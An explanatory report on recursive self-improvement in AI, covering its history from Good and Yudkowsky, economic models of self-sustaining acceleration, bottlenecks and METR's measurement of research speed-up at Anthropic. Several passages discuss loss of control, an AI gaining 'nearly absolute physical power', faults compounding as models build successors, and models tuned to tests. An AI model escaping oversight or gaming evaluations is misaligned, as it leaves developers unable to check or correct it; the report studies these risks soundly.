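# How recursive self-improvement could make AI suddenly cheap and widespread, and raise catastrophic risks together

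## What recursive self-improvement means and why it is thought to raise risk

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to research that produces more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. Writers have discussed it since the 1960s as something a future machine might do. By 2026, a weak form of it was routine at the companies building the most capable models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's model, writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software.

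Recursive self-improvement worries people for two reasons. If each generation of AI helps to build the next one faster, developers have less time to find out whether a new system does what they intend before a more capable one replaces it. Faster research may also make any given ability cheaper. Something only one company could do in spring might be available to thousands of people by winter, and a few of them would use it to do harm. Both outcomes depend on several steps, any of which might not happen.

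### How developers build and run a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A language model takes in text and repeatedly produces the next fragment. Its parameters start out random, so its output is gibberish at first. During training, the program predicts a piece of text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the prediction better. It repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Researchers call this first stage of training pretraining, and they call the size of the remaining error the loss.

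The model then goes through more training. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes one common method, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and training reinforces the kind of text that led to right answers. When training ends, the developer fixes the parameters, and anyone with a copy can run the model, a process engineers call inference.

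All of this takes computing power, or compute, and the amount depends on the methods. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a better method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Their simplest measure uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match its pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. For the whole process of building a model, including later stages, they cite one estimate of efficiency gains of 3.5 times a year and another of 10 times, so any single figure is uncertain.

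Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that doubles its chips and triples its efficiency can train a model that would earlier have taken six times the compute. But efficiency gains can vary with the scale of training. Cunningham and colleagues report work by Hans Gundlach and others which found that pretraining efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scales and only 1.5 at small ones. A method that saves a large company a lot of money may therefore do much less for a developer with a small budget.

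Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training compute goes into the run that produces the finished model. Experimental compute is used to test ideas beforehand, including those that fail. Inference compute runs finished models, whether for customers or for the developer's own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% went to experiments.

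### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's seed

The argument that such a loop could run away goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities (quoted in Barrat, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*). Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

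Good granted that a machine with only ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. He judged it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century (the quotation archive organism.earth preserves the passage).

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote this sentence usually leave out the condition. He also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, by then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" in his opening line should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

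The 1965 argument is weakest where it claims that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement may be small, and the next one may be harder to make. Cunningham and colleagues argue that an explosion need not follow if good ideas become harder to find or if some other input, such as experimental compute, runs short.

Later writers mostly made bigger claims before anyone filled the gap. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and called that point "the Singularity". Tom Cunningham quotes him in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a list of how different authors have described the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent his career on the dangers of advanced AI, popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and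 may have coined it. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) replaced Good's machine, which starts out above human ability, with a "seed" AI that starts at a lower level and becomes more capable by improving itself, as its programmers designed it to do.

Yudkowsky took a single such AI as his default case. He thought an extremely rapid rise was the most likely outcome and also the prudent one to plan for. The first AI to pass human ability this way would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Price and availability hardly matter in this scenario, because one system arrives first and the outcome depends on its goals. But Yudkowsky also wrote that a cautious designer should assume that, in a world of many AIs, a single hostile one, "possibly among millions", could severely damage humanity. That assumption is much closer to current worries about widely available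 models.

Yudkowsky argued for speed in a blog post of 1 December 2008, *Recursive Self-Improvement*. He expected that a process already good at improving other processes, once turned on itself, would either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a runaway rise. He thought progress at a familiar human pace extremely unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson argued against him that year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades and each invention gives the next inventor something to build on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, collected the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In the later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky restated the problem as a question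 about growth rates, namely what return an AI gets when it reinvests its thinking ability in improving that ability. Economists now treat the problem in roughly that form.

### Three meanings of one term

In its loosest sense, recursive self-improvement means any contribution that AI makes to its own improvement. AI has been doing this for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost every technology since the dawn of humanity has done the same, because people use tools to make better tools.

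Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company says "We are not there yet" and does not consider this outcome inevitable.

Because of this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues set the term aside and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, a state in which AI systems alone can keep progress speeding up even if the supply of human researchers, chips and other outside inputs stops growing. They roughly estimate that the loop is not yet strong enough for this, though it appears to be strengthening.

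Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. If a company replaced all its researchers with AI, it would meet Anthropic's definition immediately, but progress could still slow if each improvement took ten times as much research as the last. If people still chose the research questions while AI did everything else, research would not be fully automated, but capabilities might still rise faster and faster without extra staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish research that AI could do as well as people at the same cost from research that companies have actually handed over to AI, because regulation or slow adoption can keep people in jobs that AI could do.

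The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has shifted in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues define it strictly, in mathematical terms, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, but in wider use it means a very fast and very large rise in capabilities.

The loose sense of recursive self-improvement is the most useful one for thinking about risk, as long as self-sustaining acceleration has a separate name. A loop that still needs human direction and ever more chips fails both of the stricter tests, but it could fit two years of progress into one. That would be just as hard on the people who have to patch software or write safety rules, whatever economists called it.

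### What exactly gets cheaper

"AI is getting cheaper" can refer to any of three prices, and they move for different reasons.

The first developer to reach a capability pays for everything it tried along the way, including the failed experiments and the people who ran them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models.

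A later developer faces the cost of reproducing the capability, but it knows that this is possible and may know how the leader did it. If the OpenAI estimate is right, about nine-tenths of research compute went to experiments and one-tenth to final runs. A rival with the complete recipe could in principle skip most of the experiments. In practice, leaders keep recipes secret and a follower would need some experiments of its own, so a tenfold saving is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. One shortcut is distillation, training a new model on an existing model's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities.

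Running the model is a separate cost. When a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download (an open-weight model), the person who downloads it pays only for the chips and electricity to run it (inference), not for the experiments or training. Inference costs don't necessarily fall when training costs do. Salvaggio notes that training on checkable problems leads models to produce longer text, which makes a correct answer more likely but takes more inference compute. Developers can also pay for a longer training run to get a model that needs less compute per answer, or the reverse.

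Fixed-capability cost is the price of training or running a model at a given level of ability. It can fall steeply even as the best model becomes more expensive than ever, so the leading companies' budgets are a poor guide to what last year's abilities cost now. AI-assisted research might lower running costs first. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to verify, such as in making inference more efficient, rather than in designing new model architectures. They reason from first principles and call for data to test this expectation.

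### The argument in five claims

The case that recursive self-improvement raises catastrophic risk can be broken into five claims.

1. AI speeds up AI research. AI systems write code, run experiments and increasingly propose what to try next, so developers find improvements sooner. The claim is false if the work that AI takes over was never what held research back. Anthropic itself invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing by which the parts that have not sped up cap the pace of the whole, and reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. The speed-up would also run out early if AI stayed strong on automatically checkable tasks and weak at choosing hypotheses or abandoning a failed approach, which is how Salvaggio sees it.

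2. Faster research lowers fixed-capability cost. More discoveries a year should mean less compute for the same ability. This fails if the discoveries help only the very largest training runs. It also fails if AI research agents make quick progress on narrow benchmarks while the abilities that matter elsewhere, in biology for instance, cost as much as before.

3. Lower cost puts a capability in more hands sooner. That is wrong if price was not what kept people out. A developer may refuse to release a model, or guard its methods well enough that nobody can copy them. Cunningham and colleagues raise nearly the opposite possibility, in which fast progress turns a small technical lead into a vast one and a single company or government ends up far ahead of everybody else.

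4. Defences and oversight do not speed up as much. Anthropic offers an example from Project Glasswing, in which its Mythos Preview model searched important software for security flaws. Within weeks the model had found more than ten thousand serious ones, and the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to patching them. Laws and public institutions tend to move more slowly than software teams. The claim is false if defenders get the new abilities early and turn them into protection as fast as attackers turn them into attacks, or if AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else.

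5. Misuse and loss of control therefore both become likelier. More people could attempt serious harm while defences are unfinished, and developers would have less time to notice AI systems acting against their operators' intentions. Anthropic describes how rare faults in present models could compound as models build their successors. This conclusion fails if large-scale harm depends mainly on things that AI research does not make cheaper, such as materials and hands-on skill, and if more capable systems turn out to be no harder to control. If only one of those conditions holds, one risk rises without the other.

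Loss of control and misuse depend on different conditions. A single developer whose AI systems build their successors faster than its staff can check them would be enough for loss of control, even if models stayed expensive and few people had access. Misuse depends on access, but it can grow without recursive self-improvement. In one future that Anthropic sketches, progress stalls at the present level, and the company still expects major changes as existing models spread through the economy. It considers that future unlikely and thinks a different one is probably under way, in which AI does most of the development work while people set the direction. Recursive self-improvement therefore matters for misuse to the extent that it makes a dangerous ability cheap sooner, and the danger depends on whether that leaves defenders enough time.

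## When AI-driven research keeps accelerating and when it slows

Each improvement in AI gives researchers a better tool, but it also uses up an idea, so the next improvement may take more work to find. Progress keeps speeding up only if the better tool more than makes up for the harder search. Economists compared these two effects long before anyone applied the comparison to AI, and their method gives an exact condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

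### Why the dividing line is 1

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Call the current level of algorithmic efficiency A and the amount of research labour L. The improvement that researchers add each month is then proportional to

L^λ × A^(1−β)

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord explains the exponents. Lambda (λ) is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, so twice as many get less than twice as much done. Beta (β) is above zero because people find the easy ideas first.

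The exponent on A, written here as E, is an elasticity. It is the percentage by which monthly improvements rise when existing efficiency is 1% higher and the number of researchers stays the same. The growth rate of efficiency is the monthly improvement divided by existing efficiency, so with a fixed number of researchers it rises over time if E is above 1 and falls if E is below 1. For example, after a tenfold gain in efficiency, researchers must add ten times as much each month to keep the same growth rate. If E is 0.8, they add only 6.3 times as much (10 to the power 0.8), and the growth rate falls to 0.63 of its old value. If E is 1.2, they add 15.8 times as much, and the growth rate rises to 1.58 times its old value.

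The table shows how quickly the paths separate if efficiency starts out tripling each year and E stays constant.

| E | Growth rate after a tenfold gain | Time for the first tenfold gain | Time for the second | Time for the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 of the old rate | 2.7 years | 4.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.0 | unchanged | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.2 | 1.58 times the old rate | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |

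If E is 1.2, an infinite number of tenfold gains would fit into about 4.6 years, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field literally expects this, since progress would hit some limit first. But such a curve could still describe a few years of real progress better than an ordinary exponential does.

With human researchers alone, E has been well below 1 in every industry that Cunningham and colleagues mention, from agriculture to semiconductors. In the best-known case, computer chips, the number of transistors on a chip has grown by a steady 35% a year, but the research effort behind that growth has increased nearly twentyfold since 1971, according to New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder*. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find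 too, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a summary of the current debate.

AI progress could still accelerate even as new ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip grew 35% a year, or twentyfold every ten years, which was much faster than the number of chip researchers grew. If every gain in chips had brought a matching gain in researchers, chip progress would have accelerated. AI might bring such gains to its own field, because better AI could do more of the research.

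### Adding AI to the research staff

Cunningham and colleagues add a quantity that Jones didn't need, the capability of AI systems. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and it helps produce new improvements. Existing efficiency therefore affects new improvements directly, through the supply of remaining ideas, and also through capability, because more efficient training gives a better model, which does more research.

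The strength of a path with several steps is the product of the elasticities along it, and E is the sum of the strengths of all paths. Suppose the direct path contributes 0.5, 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises monthly improvements by 0.8%. The path through capability then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so E is 0.9 and growth slows. If better models become more useful in research, so that the 0.8 rises to 1.2, that path contributes 0.6, E is 1.1, and growth speeds up even if ideas are no easier to find.

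The simplest case is full automation, which Ord illustrates with a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which AI systems already do research as well as people. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour grows in proportion to efficiency. This changes the exponent on A from 1−β to 1+λ−β. The exponent is always below 1 when only humans do research, but full automation raises it above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, which means that the extra researchers' contribution outweighs the growing difficulty of the ideas. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" because the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He treats it as a lower bound, since they could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

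### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three quantities, and the product must exceed 1. The quantities are the efficiency that extra research effort eventually brings, the capability that extra efficiency brings, and the research effort that extra capability brings.

One estimate puts the return to research effort at about 1. Efficiency and research effort, measured as staff and chips weighted by spending, both roughly tripled each year in the period studied, so a 1% rise in effort went with about a 1% rise in efficiency.

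The measure of capability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Models trained with about 2.7 times as much compute score about 6.5 points higher, and the calibration treats a gain in efficiency as equal to the same gain in compute. To add one ECI point, efficiency must therefore rise by roughly 1/6.5, or 15%.

The remaining factor is how much research a better model adds. If a model one point better lets the same company do 15% more research, capabilities can keep growing at the same pace without more staff or chips. Above 15%, the acceleration is self-sustaining. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

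No study has directly measured how much each additional point raises engineers' productivity, so the estimate is rough. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, engineers in a survey that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

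Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it covers tasks that people do, which are only part of research. They also compare a productivity gain from Mythos Preview with a different model's index score. Other evidence suggests smaller gains. They cite a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over 16 points, that would be 2% to 4% per point. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that an eightfold rise in merged code per person at Anthropic implies a gain of more than 2 times for individual researchers, or at least a little over 4% per point.

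The 9% is also an average, and the gain per point may have risen steeply. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have brought a 19% gain, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the effect has been growing.

The threshold could also change, because it is based on efficiency and effort both tripling each year. The paper cites one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If effort still tripled and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But effort has probably been growing faster lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort now grew ninefold a year while efficiency still tripled, the threshold would be about 31%.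 So the conclusion that the loop is too weak could be reversed by a change in a growth rate that only the companies can measure. In a note on the paper, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Why Naam finds a much bigger gap

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam claims in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the gap between 9% and 15% is a factor of only 1.7. Naam uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues, so the difference has to come from his inputs.

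The 9% is based on a productivity figure that the people who use it consider too high, so 1.7 is close to the smallest defensible gap for that period. Cunningham and colleagues also describe another way to estimate the research value of a better model, based on what companies spend. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input roughly matches how much that input contributes. AI systems that do research run on inference compute, so the effect of one more ECI point is the share of research spending that goes to inference, multiplied by the value of a better model relative to more copies of the old one. They put that relative value at 0.15 to 0.3.

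Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their research budgets goes to inference. If it were 10%, one more point would add between 1.5% and 3% to research effort, a tenth to a fifth of the threshold. So a modest share is enough to produce Naam's whole range. By the same arithmetic, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on inference before the loop could sustain itself. At the lower value, even the entire budget would fall slightly short.

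This method also has problems. The 0.15 to 0.3 range comes from research published in 2023 and combines results from studies that used different tasks and generations of models. Budgets also change quickly, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows, so a gap that was fivefold a year ago may now be much smaller.

Naam supports his view with OpenAI's own figures. According to his follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. This shows that counting AI activity greatly exaggerates its effect. The AI may still have contributed a lot to each experiment, because the number of experiments also depends on how many chips the researchers have. With a fixed supply of chips, better thinking would lead to better experiments rather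 than more of them. Naam calls his calibration tentative and says he may be wrong, as many forecasters of AI have been.

The 9% estimate looks too high as an average for 2025 and early 2026, and Naam's estimate of the gap may already be too large for late 2026. Both estimates put the loop below the threshold.

### Experimental compute

The calibration describes the loop at one moment, and the loop can weaken later if an input that AI can't supply runs short. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) describe the disagreement in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Some researchers expect better software alone to compress several years of progress into one. Others agree that AI would speed up research but expect something to block the loop, possibly the supply of computing power, which is a leading candidate.

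If AI systems proposed ideas a hundred times as fast but had no more chips to test them on, most of the ideas might have to wait. Or extra thinking could partly replace experiments, because a good researcher picks more promising tests and learns more from each one.

Economists call the ease of replacing one input, such as compute, with another, such as labour, the elasticity of substitution. In the standard formula, with labour and compute counting equally at the start, an elasticity of 2 means that a hundredfold increase in research labour on the same chips raises total research effort about 30 times. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase doesn't quite double research effort, and no number of additional researchers could more than double it.

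In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the real value by fitting two versions of this formula to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, describe the findings as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If methods that work on small models often fail on big ones, researchers must test near full scale, and the same chips allow fewer tests each year. If small tests are reliable, a fixed supply of chips limits research much less, because better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a test model of a given ability.

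Hans Gundlach and others found that efficiency has grown faster at large scale, which is some evidence for the pessimistic side. Part of what looks like better algorithms may come from bigger training runs. Without growth in training compute, that part of the progress would shrink, and the loop would be weaker than one would estimate from the historical numbers.

A company could run experiments to find out what limits its research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or varying the amount of AI labour instead. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, that would suggest a real bottleneck.

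### Human judgement and very large teams of agents

Research also needs people as long as AI can't do every part of it. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a result by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In their model, automating invention makes growth keep accelerating only if people are no longer needed for any part of it. If people still have to do some sufficiently important part, growth stays steady. For example, if AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and the rest took people as long as before, research would speed up at most tenfold.

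A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, and the part of research that needs people may keep shrinking. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that it may be a while before an AI can negotiate to buy a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. But it also notes that designing new algorithms seemed relatively safe from automation until Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve began doing it.

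People disagree most about "taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas got high ratings relative to human ones, and another that found AI systems weak at both judging ideas and carrying them out. A high rating for an untested idea is weaker evidence than the results of pursuing it, so the first study doesn't show that AI has the kind of taste that matters for recursive self-improvement.

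Models of an intelligence explosion often rely on something like the idea that an enormous number of AI researchers could make up for mediocre judgement. Naam says Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use an illustration in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume a larger effect, in which doubling research labour raises the rate of software improvement about 2.6 times. That is more optimistic than Jones's model, in which doubling the labour can at most double the rate (λ can't exceed 1) because researchers get in each other's way.

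Naam compared such assumptions with experiments on agents working in parallel. In the clearest evidence he found from larger teams, gains were logarithmic or worse, so each tenfold increase in agents added at most as much as the last. The loop can't sustain itself with such returns if every doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, similarly expects repetition and waste to grow as developers add agents and compute, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

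But these experiments measure whether more agents can solve harder problems, and Naam agrees that more agents solve many problems faster. So the effect of adding agents depends heavily on what AI research mostly consists of. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is unusually good at, with many small gains open to anyone persistent enough. If he is right, speed alone could produce much of the progress. Naam expects that a self-sustaining loop would need conceptual breakthroughs, and he doubts that large teams of agents help much with those.

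The evidence on teams may also soon be out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents, working for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools to message each other. Experiments with agents without such training may understate what a team can do. But a single success with 10,000 agents doesn't show how many of them were necessary.

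### Data and the time each generation takes

Models learn from data, so a shortage of good data could slow capability gains even if algorithms kept improving. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If so, some past gains won't repeat. Cunningham and colleagues consider better filtering of pretraining text a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about the data and practice environments that developers use later in training, because AI could help produce those. They also cite work by Anson Ho and others, who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data, in which case data would not become the limit.

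AI can produce useful training data most easily where a computer can check the answers. In mathematics, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes, a model generates many problems with solutions, a checker throws out the wrong ones, and the developer trains the next model on the rest. A similar method works for code, which helps the improvement loop because so much AI research is programming. It helps much less in fields where only real-world testing can show whether an answer is right.

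Time also limits how fast AI-driven research can accelerate. A better training method doesn't make anyone more productive until a developer has trained a model with it and researchers have started using that model. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the usual equations leave it out, because in them each improvement helps with the next immediately.

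Suppose every generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After two years efficiency has risen 1,024 times, but even if this pattern continues, efficiency stays finite at every date. Now suppose each generation only doubles efficiency but takes half as long as the one before: six months, then three months, then six weeks. On paper, infinitely many generations fit into a single year, so efficiency becomes infinite by the end of it. Ord proves that efficiency can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, however large the improvements are. Since training runs, experiments and chip production all take some minimum time, he expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

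Some improvements speed up AI research sooner than others. Software that runs an existing model at half the cost lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same budget as soon as engineers install it. A new architecture doesn't help until a company has trained a new model with it. AI research could therefore accelerate quickly at first, then more slowly once researchers have used up most of the quick improvements.

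### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for this pattern of fast gains that later fade. They consider spurts likely because AI will be better at improving some parts of model-building than others.

If training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, a tenfold improvement cuts that process to 5 units and the total from 100 to 55. Overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. The next tenfold improvement saves only 4.5 units, which raises overall efficiency by 9%. However much AI improves that process, overall efficiency can at most double. A company watching its own growth rate during the early phase might easily conclude that it had reached self-sustaining acceleration.

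Progress also slows when little room for improvement remains. For example, if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's maximum speed, engineers can at most double the code's speed.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and they note that many observers think current agents take only the low-hanging fruit. An agent new to a project could produce a burst of improvements just because nobody had made the easy ones yet. Progress would then slow until a more capable agent could make harder ones. A series of such bursts, one for each new model, would look much like steady acceleration. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to know which kinds of algorithms were improving, and developers have published very little about that.

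A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up AI progress a great deal. Full automation sharply increases research labour, and with it the rate of progress, even if the gain later fades as ideas get harder to find. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* relays one such calculation from the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The model assumed no growth in compute and a feedback strength of 0.7, where a runaway loop needs more than 1. It still gave 3.5 years' worth of progress in the first year after full automation. That result depends on one writer's choice of parameters, and estimates of this kind vary widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research based on interviews with AI researchers, which gives a range of 2 to 20 times the current pace. It also says that Tom Davidson's estimates allow for a thousandfold leap in capabilities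 within a year.

### Narrow and broad capability

So far we have treated capability as a single number. But an AI system needs only certain abilities to keep the loop going, mainly those involved in finding better algorithms, and it might gain these much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues call these abilities "narrow" capabilities, and call the ones that matter in the rest of the economy "broad" capabilities. Only narrow capabilities determine whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates.

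Broad capabilities accelerate only if gains in algorithmic efficiency keep carrying over to them. Suppose E is 1.2, so that efficiency is accelerating, but each tenfold gain in efficiency also halves the effect of further gains on broad capability. In the equations, this subtracts 0.3 from E, leaving 0.9. AI systems would then improve ever faster at AI research while their progress at most other work slowed. This could happen if, for example, better algorithms alone were enough for AI to surpass people at optimizing code, but other jobs required data that nobody had collected.

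Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thinks something like this is likely. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* he asks whether intelligence is a few general skills for learning anything or a large collection of separate abilities. He points out that students who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard jobs well, but a nation would not get rich by training its people mainly in mathematics and selling the world mathematical advice. METR reported that the rate at which Anthropic was improving its models on key metrics had roughly doubled, and Hanson notes that some people read this as a one-time jump or as developers tuning models to the tests.

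The opposite view relies on gains in one area spilling over into others. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, but they give an example of how it could broaden. An AI system trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. A system using that algorithm could learn other jobs quickly without a large dataset for each.

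Cunningham and colleagues expect the fast gains in tasks that are easy to check, a "narrow" group that still includes much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research. Breaking into computer systems is partly programming, and success is often easy to check. Hanson grants that a single AI far ahead of the others in military and security coding could upset the balance of power, though he worries less if many companies offer similar systems. Slow progress in the wider economy would therefore be poor evidence that dangerous abilities were also advancing slowly.

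### When revenue buys more compute

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds chips and staff constant. But a company with better models earns more money and buys more chips, which it uses to build even better models. This economic loop can keep progress accelerating even when the research loop is too weak to do so alone.

When Cunningham and colleagues include economic feedback, the total that must exceed 1 has three parts. The first is the research loop described above. The second is revenue that pays for more training compute and data, which raise capability without any new algorithm. The third is revenue that pays for more experimental and inference compute, which speeds up the search for algorithms. At 9% per ECI point, the research loop contributes about 0.6, so the two economic parts would have to contribute the other 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated these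 parts, which would require five more elasticities, including how much revenue or economic output rises with capability. They list this as future work.

Growth in one company's revenue is enough to sustain the economic loop, even if AI doesn't transform the whole economy. Frontier AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But investors rather than customers fund most of these companies' spending, so investment can outpace revenue for a while and fall suddenly if investors lose confidence. AI's effects on the economy as a whole are still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

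Building data centres is also slower than the research loop. A new algorithm can spread through a company in days, while a data centre needs land, electricity and chips from factories that already have other customers. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that the size of the economy eventually limits spending on AI, if productivity doesn't grow fast enough to support it. Local politics is already a limit. In the first three months of 2026, opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

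## What has been measured inside AI companies

A few companies hold most of the data that could show how strong the improvement loop is. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which gave outsiders an unusually close look at some of this data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that the company's use of AI was probably the main reason. Both conclusions could be right even if the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

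### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces a list of what METR could see, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

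The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR also made an overall judgement based on the interviews and other internal data. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They disagreed, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

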